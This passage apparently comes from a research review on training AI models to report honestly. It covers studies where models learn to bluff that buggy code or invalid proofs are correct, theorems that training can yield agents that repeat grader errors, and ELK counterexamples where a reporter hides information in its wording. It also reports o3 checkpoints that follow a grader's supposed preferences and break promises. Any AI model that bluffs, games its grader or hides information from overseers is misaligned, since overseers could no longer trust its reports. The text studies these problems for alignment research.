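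Calling a buggy function correct is a bluff, and the break-even point given earlier, pr/b = 1, compares it with an honest attempt that succeeds with probability p. This comparison leaves out the functions that have no bug. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a fuller condition, under which a training step makes the model more honest about buggy functions only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate of the model's attempts, with more weight on functions about which it still gives both answers. Because GRPO compares answers within a group, a function that always gets the same answer provides no training signal for honesty. The term κ comes from the functions without bugs. Training rightly reinforces "correct" on those, but this also makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy ones. κ measures the strength of this effect relative to the effect of the buggy functions themselves.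 It fades once the model nearly always recognizes correct functions, because their groups then contain no disagreement to learn from. The derivation approximates the influence of each question on each other question with an average.

This explains why honesty fell in some runs before it recovered. On logic puzzles with the reward set slightly above break-even, the share of honest answers fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose to between 94% and 98%. On code, it fell almost to zero and was still rising when training ended.

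In seven combinations of task and starting model, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, defined as 20% honest answers or fewer. In six of the seven, the researchers found a lower ratio at which every run collapsed, ending with at most 3% honest answers.

#### Random pay

To test whether the checking itself mattered, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery that gave a reward of r at random, whether or not the model's proof worked. The probability of a reward equaled the model's success rate before training, so the checker and the lottery gave the same expected reward at the start of training.

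In nine matched pairs of runs below break-even, all the lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs stayed honest and two ended in between. Honesty recovered just below break-even because the checker rewards only attempts that work. In the four checked runs at a ratio of 0.95, the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, and honesty recovered to between 68% and 85%. Under the lottery, the success rate stayed near its starting level, so bluffing remained the better choice.

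A developer can use this by giving a large reward at first and reducing it once the model succeeds often enough. In three runs on the harder puzzles, a model first trained with a reward only for valid proofs stayed at least 67% honest after the large reward was reduced. When the same starting model was trained with the smaller reward from the beginning, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% before ending between 20% and 47%.

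#### Paying too much for honesty

Rewarding a proven bug far more than an unchecked "correct" is a safeguard only up to a point, because too large a reward also leads models to report bugs in correct functions. Before training, two code models recognized 80% and 74% of correct functions. After training with the reward for a proven bug at twice the break-even level, they recognized 79% and 78%. At three times break-even, they recognized 45% and 52%, calling about half of the correct functions buggy. A developer who counted only the bugs found would have missed this problem, since both models reported about 90% of the buggy functions as buggy.

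Training on buggy functions alone had a more extreme effect. One model reached the point of calling every correct function buggy within 30 steps.

#### What the collapsed models still represent

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether models that had learned to bluff still distinguished internally between puzzles where the conclusion follows and puzzles where it doesn't. Before training, they fitted a probe to the model's activations to separate the two kinds. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

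But the probe's scores had shifted, so with the original cutoff its output matched the bluff on 55% to 98% of the puzzles where the conclusion doesn't follow. An overseer could fix this by moving the cutoff, but would need some puzzles with known answers to choose the new one. The result also doesn't show that the models still used the distinction, which is one of the conditions for calling a decoded quantity a belief.

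All of these models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many results near the threshold come from only one or two runs. The approach also requires evidence to check reports against. An agent can prove that a login page has a security hole by breaking in, but it usually can't prove that there isn't one. Some questions, such as whether the agent noticed a fault before submitting its patch, may have no proof either way.

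### When the grader is right throughout training

A careful developer might train the agent only on questions that reviewers always answer correctly. The second theorem of Friedl and colleagues shows that this may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. This can happen if the reviewers would make a mistake in some situation outside training, and the training method does not favor any one of the agents that earn the highest reward in training.

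The proof compares two goals that an agent could acquire: stating the most likely truth and stating what the grader believes. The same answers satisfy both goals throughout training, so an agent that perfectly pursues the second earns full reward. An indifferent method may therefore produce this agent, which repeats the grader's errors.

It is hard to dispute that graders err somewhere, and assuming a perfect grader in training only helps the developer. The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption of indifference. By the paper's definition, a method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. The simulator is one of the agents that earn full reward, so the conclusion that the method may produce it follows almost immediately. By the same reasoning, the method may also produce an honest agent. The theorem gives no probability for either,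 so a simulator could arise almost every time or almost never.

The argument applies to any skill that training can't cover completely. A model that has learned to add numbers of up to six digits might still add seven-digit numbers incorrectly, and its training scores wouldn't show this. Whether it makes these errors depends on the network and how it learns.

Actual training methods favor some solutions in this way. They start from particular weights, usually those of a model already trained on a lot of text, and change them in small steps, which makes some solutions much easier to reach than others. If developers knew that honest reporters were easier to reach, the theorem would not apply. GPT-4.1 was trained to admit false answers, and this carried over to admitting hidden objectives, which is some evidence that honesty can generalize well. But if simulators are easier to reach, developers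 are in a worse position than the theorem implies.

In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues say the result covers every feedback-based method that depends only on the agent's behavior, but their proof relies on the narrower premise of indifference. A method could judge agents only by their answers and still have a known tendency to produce honest agents. The theorem does establish that a perfect training score can't guarantee honesty by itself. A guarantee would need further evidence, such as knowledge of which solutions training favors or a way to inspect the model's internal states.

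### Making the honest reporter easier to learn

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had proposed a way to change what training favors. He worried that learning algorithms tend to find simple solutions and that the simulator is simpler than an honest reporter. A model that predicts the world well already contains a model of people, so a simulator only has to look up what those people would say, while an honest reporter needs rules for translating the model's own picture of the world into ordinary language.

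He illustrated the difference in bits, where each additional bit needed to specify a model halves its probability before any training data is considered. Suppose the model of the world takes N bits, and adding the honest reporter takes another 10,000, while adding the simulator instead takes another 1,000. The simulator then has an advantage of 9,000 bits.

His first step removes this advantage by making the honest reporter pay for itself. The network contains both reporters. In the first stage, the learning process specifies both of them and half of the world model, at a cost of N/2 + 11,000 bits. In the second stage, it fills in the rest, including how people use language, but considers only versions in which the two reporters agree on a set of trusted questions. For them to agree, the people in the world model have to use language correctly. If only one version in 2^10,000 meets this condition,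 imposing it saves 10,000 bits. The total is

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000,

which is the same as for the simulator alone.

The second step breaks the tie by labeling the data in two ways. In the simple process, a person answers the question. The complex process draws on recordings, answers from many people and help from other AI systems, and catches some of the simple process's mistakes. The developer adds these corrected cases to the training data, which rules out a reporter that copies the simple process. A reporter could still copy the complex process, but that should be harder to simulate. If simulating it takes 2,000 bits, the network with an honest reporter needs 1,000 fewer bits.

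The third step is to avoid punishing honest answers by mistake. The model gives pairs of answers, and the developer trains on a pair only when graders are confident that one answer is better. A grading error pushes the model towards simulating the graders only if the model has better information than they do, and in that case it may be able to explain the error to them first.

The numbers are only illustrative. Christiano described his assumptions as somewhat heroic and thought the specific details were fairly unlikely to hold up. A commenter asked why the two reporters wouldn't simply become identical. Christiano had acknowledged a related limit, that training can always make the reporters agree by changing one to match the other. He therefore expected the first step at best to remove the simulator's advantage, and relied on the second step to favor honesty.

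The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding a reporter whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The honest reporter should do well on this measure because it draws on all of the predictor's information, while the simulator uses only what people would see. But a dishonest reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. For the login page, it could pick at random among the possibilities that reviewers haven't ruled out, so its answers would vary without revealing whether there is a hole.

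Another contest entry would force the predictor to rely on the reporter's answers to make its predictions. A simulator leaves out whatever people would miss, so the predictions would get worse. The reporter could get around this by hiding the missing information in its choice of words. These counterexamples show that neither idea works in every possible case, but not how often either would fail in practice.

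*Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a forum post, describes a method that Burns, Ye and colleagues published in 2022 that doesn't need a grader. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation opposite values, without labels for which statements are true. Across five language models, it classified answers correctly 71% of the time on average, compared with 67% for a method that used the models' own output. Because there are no labels, the probe can't learn labeling mistakes. But a grader's opinions can also be consistent in this way, so if the model represents what a grader would conclude, the probe may find that instead of what the model believes.

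### Whether reward becomes the model's aim

The same post argues that developers can't solve the problem by rewarding honest reports, because they would first need to know which reports are honest. They would probably end up with an AI that reports what people think it knows.

One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming its aim. Rare rewards directly cause very few of the updates in PPO, a common training algorithm that uses a critic. The rewards train the critic, whose changing predictions then strengthen or weaken the mechanisms behind the model's choices. The commenter thought occasional rewards for truthful answers could strengthen a mechanism that reports what the model's internal picture of the world contains. The post's author replied that the rewarded questions would have to be representative. If developers checked only simple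 facts, the model might learn to answer those correctly and invent its other answers.

The commenter's argument is a good reason not to assume that a model trained on grades will try to please its grader. It is also compatible with the second theorem, which leaves open which agent results from training, but it is less convincing against the first. If reviewers regularly reward the false answer that a page is safe, the critic learns to predict that reward, and training strengthens whatever leads the model to give that answer, whether or not the model wants the reward.

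In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models come to act on their beliefs about graders. They changed a model's beliefs by training one copy on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that prefers one way of writing code and users who prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. If each copy follows the preference its documents gave the grader, the model's behavior depends on what it believes about the grader.

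The test requires the two parties to want different things. In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that others shared it, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please the user. The researchers checked the method on three versions of the openly available gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

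They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The coding preferences were harmless, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The models tended more to side with the grader as training went on, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. Their behavior changed comparatively little when the documents set other parties against each other.

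The experiment on broken promises used the same method. The late version that broke its word 87% of the time did so only 9% of the time when the documents instead described a grader that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents lowered the earlier version's rate compared with no documents, possibly because they drew attention to honesty in general. The gap between the rates under the two beliefs is more informative, and it grew from 16 percentage points in the earlier version to 78 in the late one.

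Training a model to cheat on tests strengthened the tendency further. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results don't show that finished products behave this way, since the o3 versions had no safety training. The documents could also have differed in ways that the researchers didn't notice. And a model that does what its grader rewards is not necessarily an evaluation simulator. Nobody tested for this by asking the models to report a fact that the grader couldn't see. But if a model considers what its grader rewards, and the grader rewards agreement with its own verdicts, the model has reason to answer as a simulator would. The second theorem shows only that training could produce a simulator, and the o3 results make this more plausible for models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning.

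A developer could adapt the method to look for evaluation simulators. Two copies of the coding agent would read documents that differ only in whether reviewers can detect a certain kind of security hole. Each copy would say whether a page with such a hole is safe. An honest agent that notices the hole should report it whichever documents it read, while a simulator would report it only if it believed reviewers could see it. The overseer would need some pages with known holes, but the agent's answers would provide information that its training score can't. The test could still miss a simulator that didn't absorb the documents. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall the invented preferences on some tasks.
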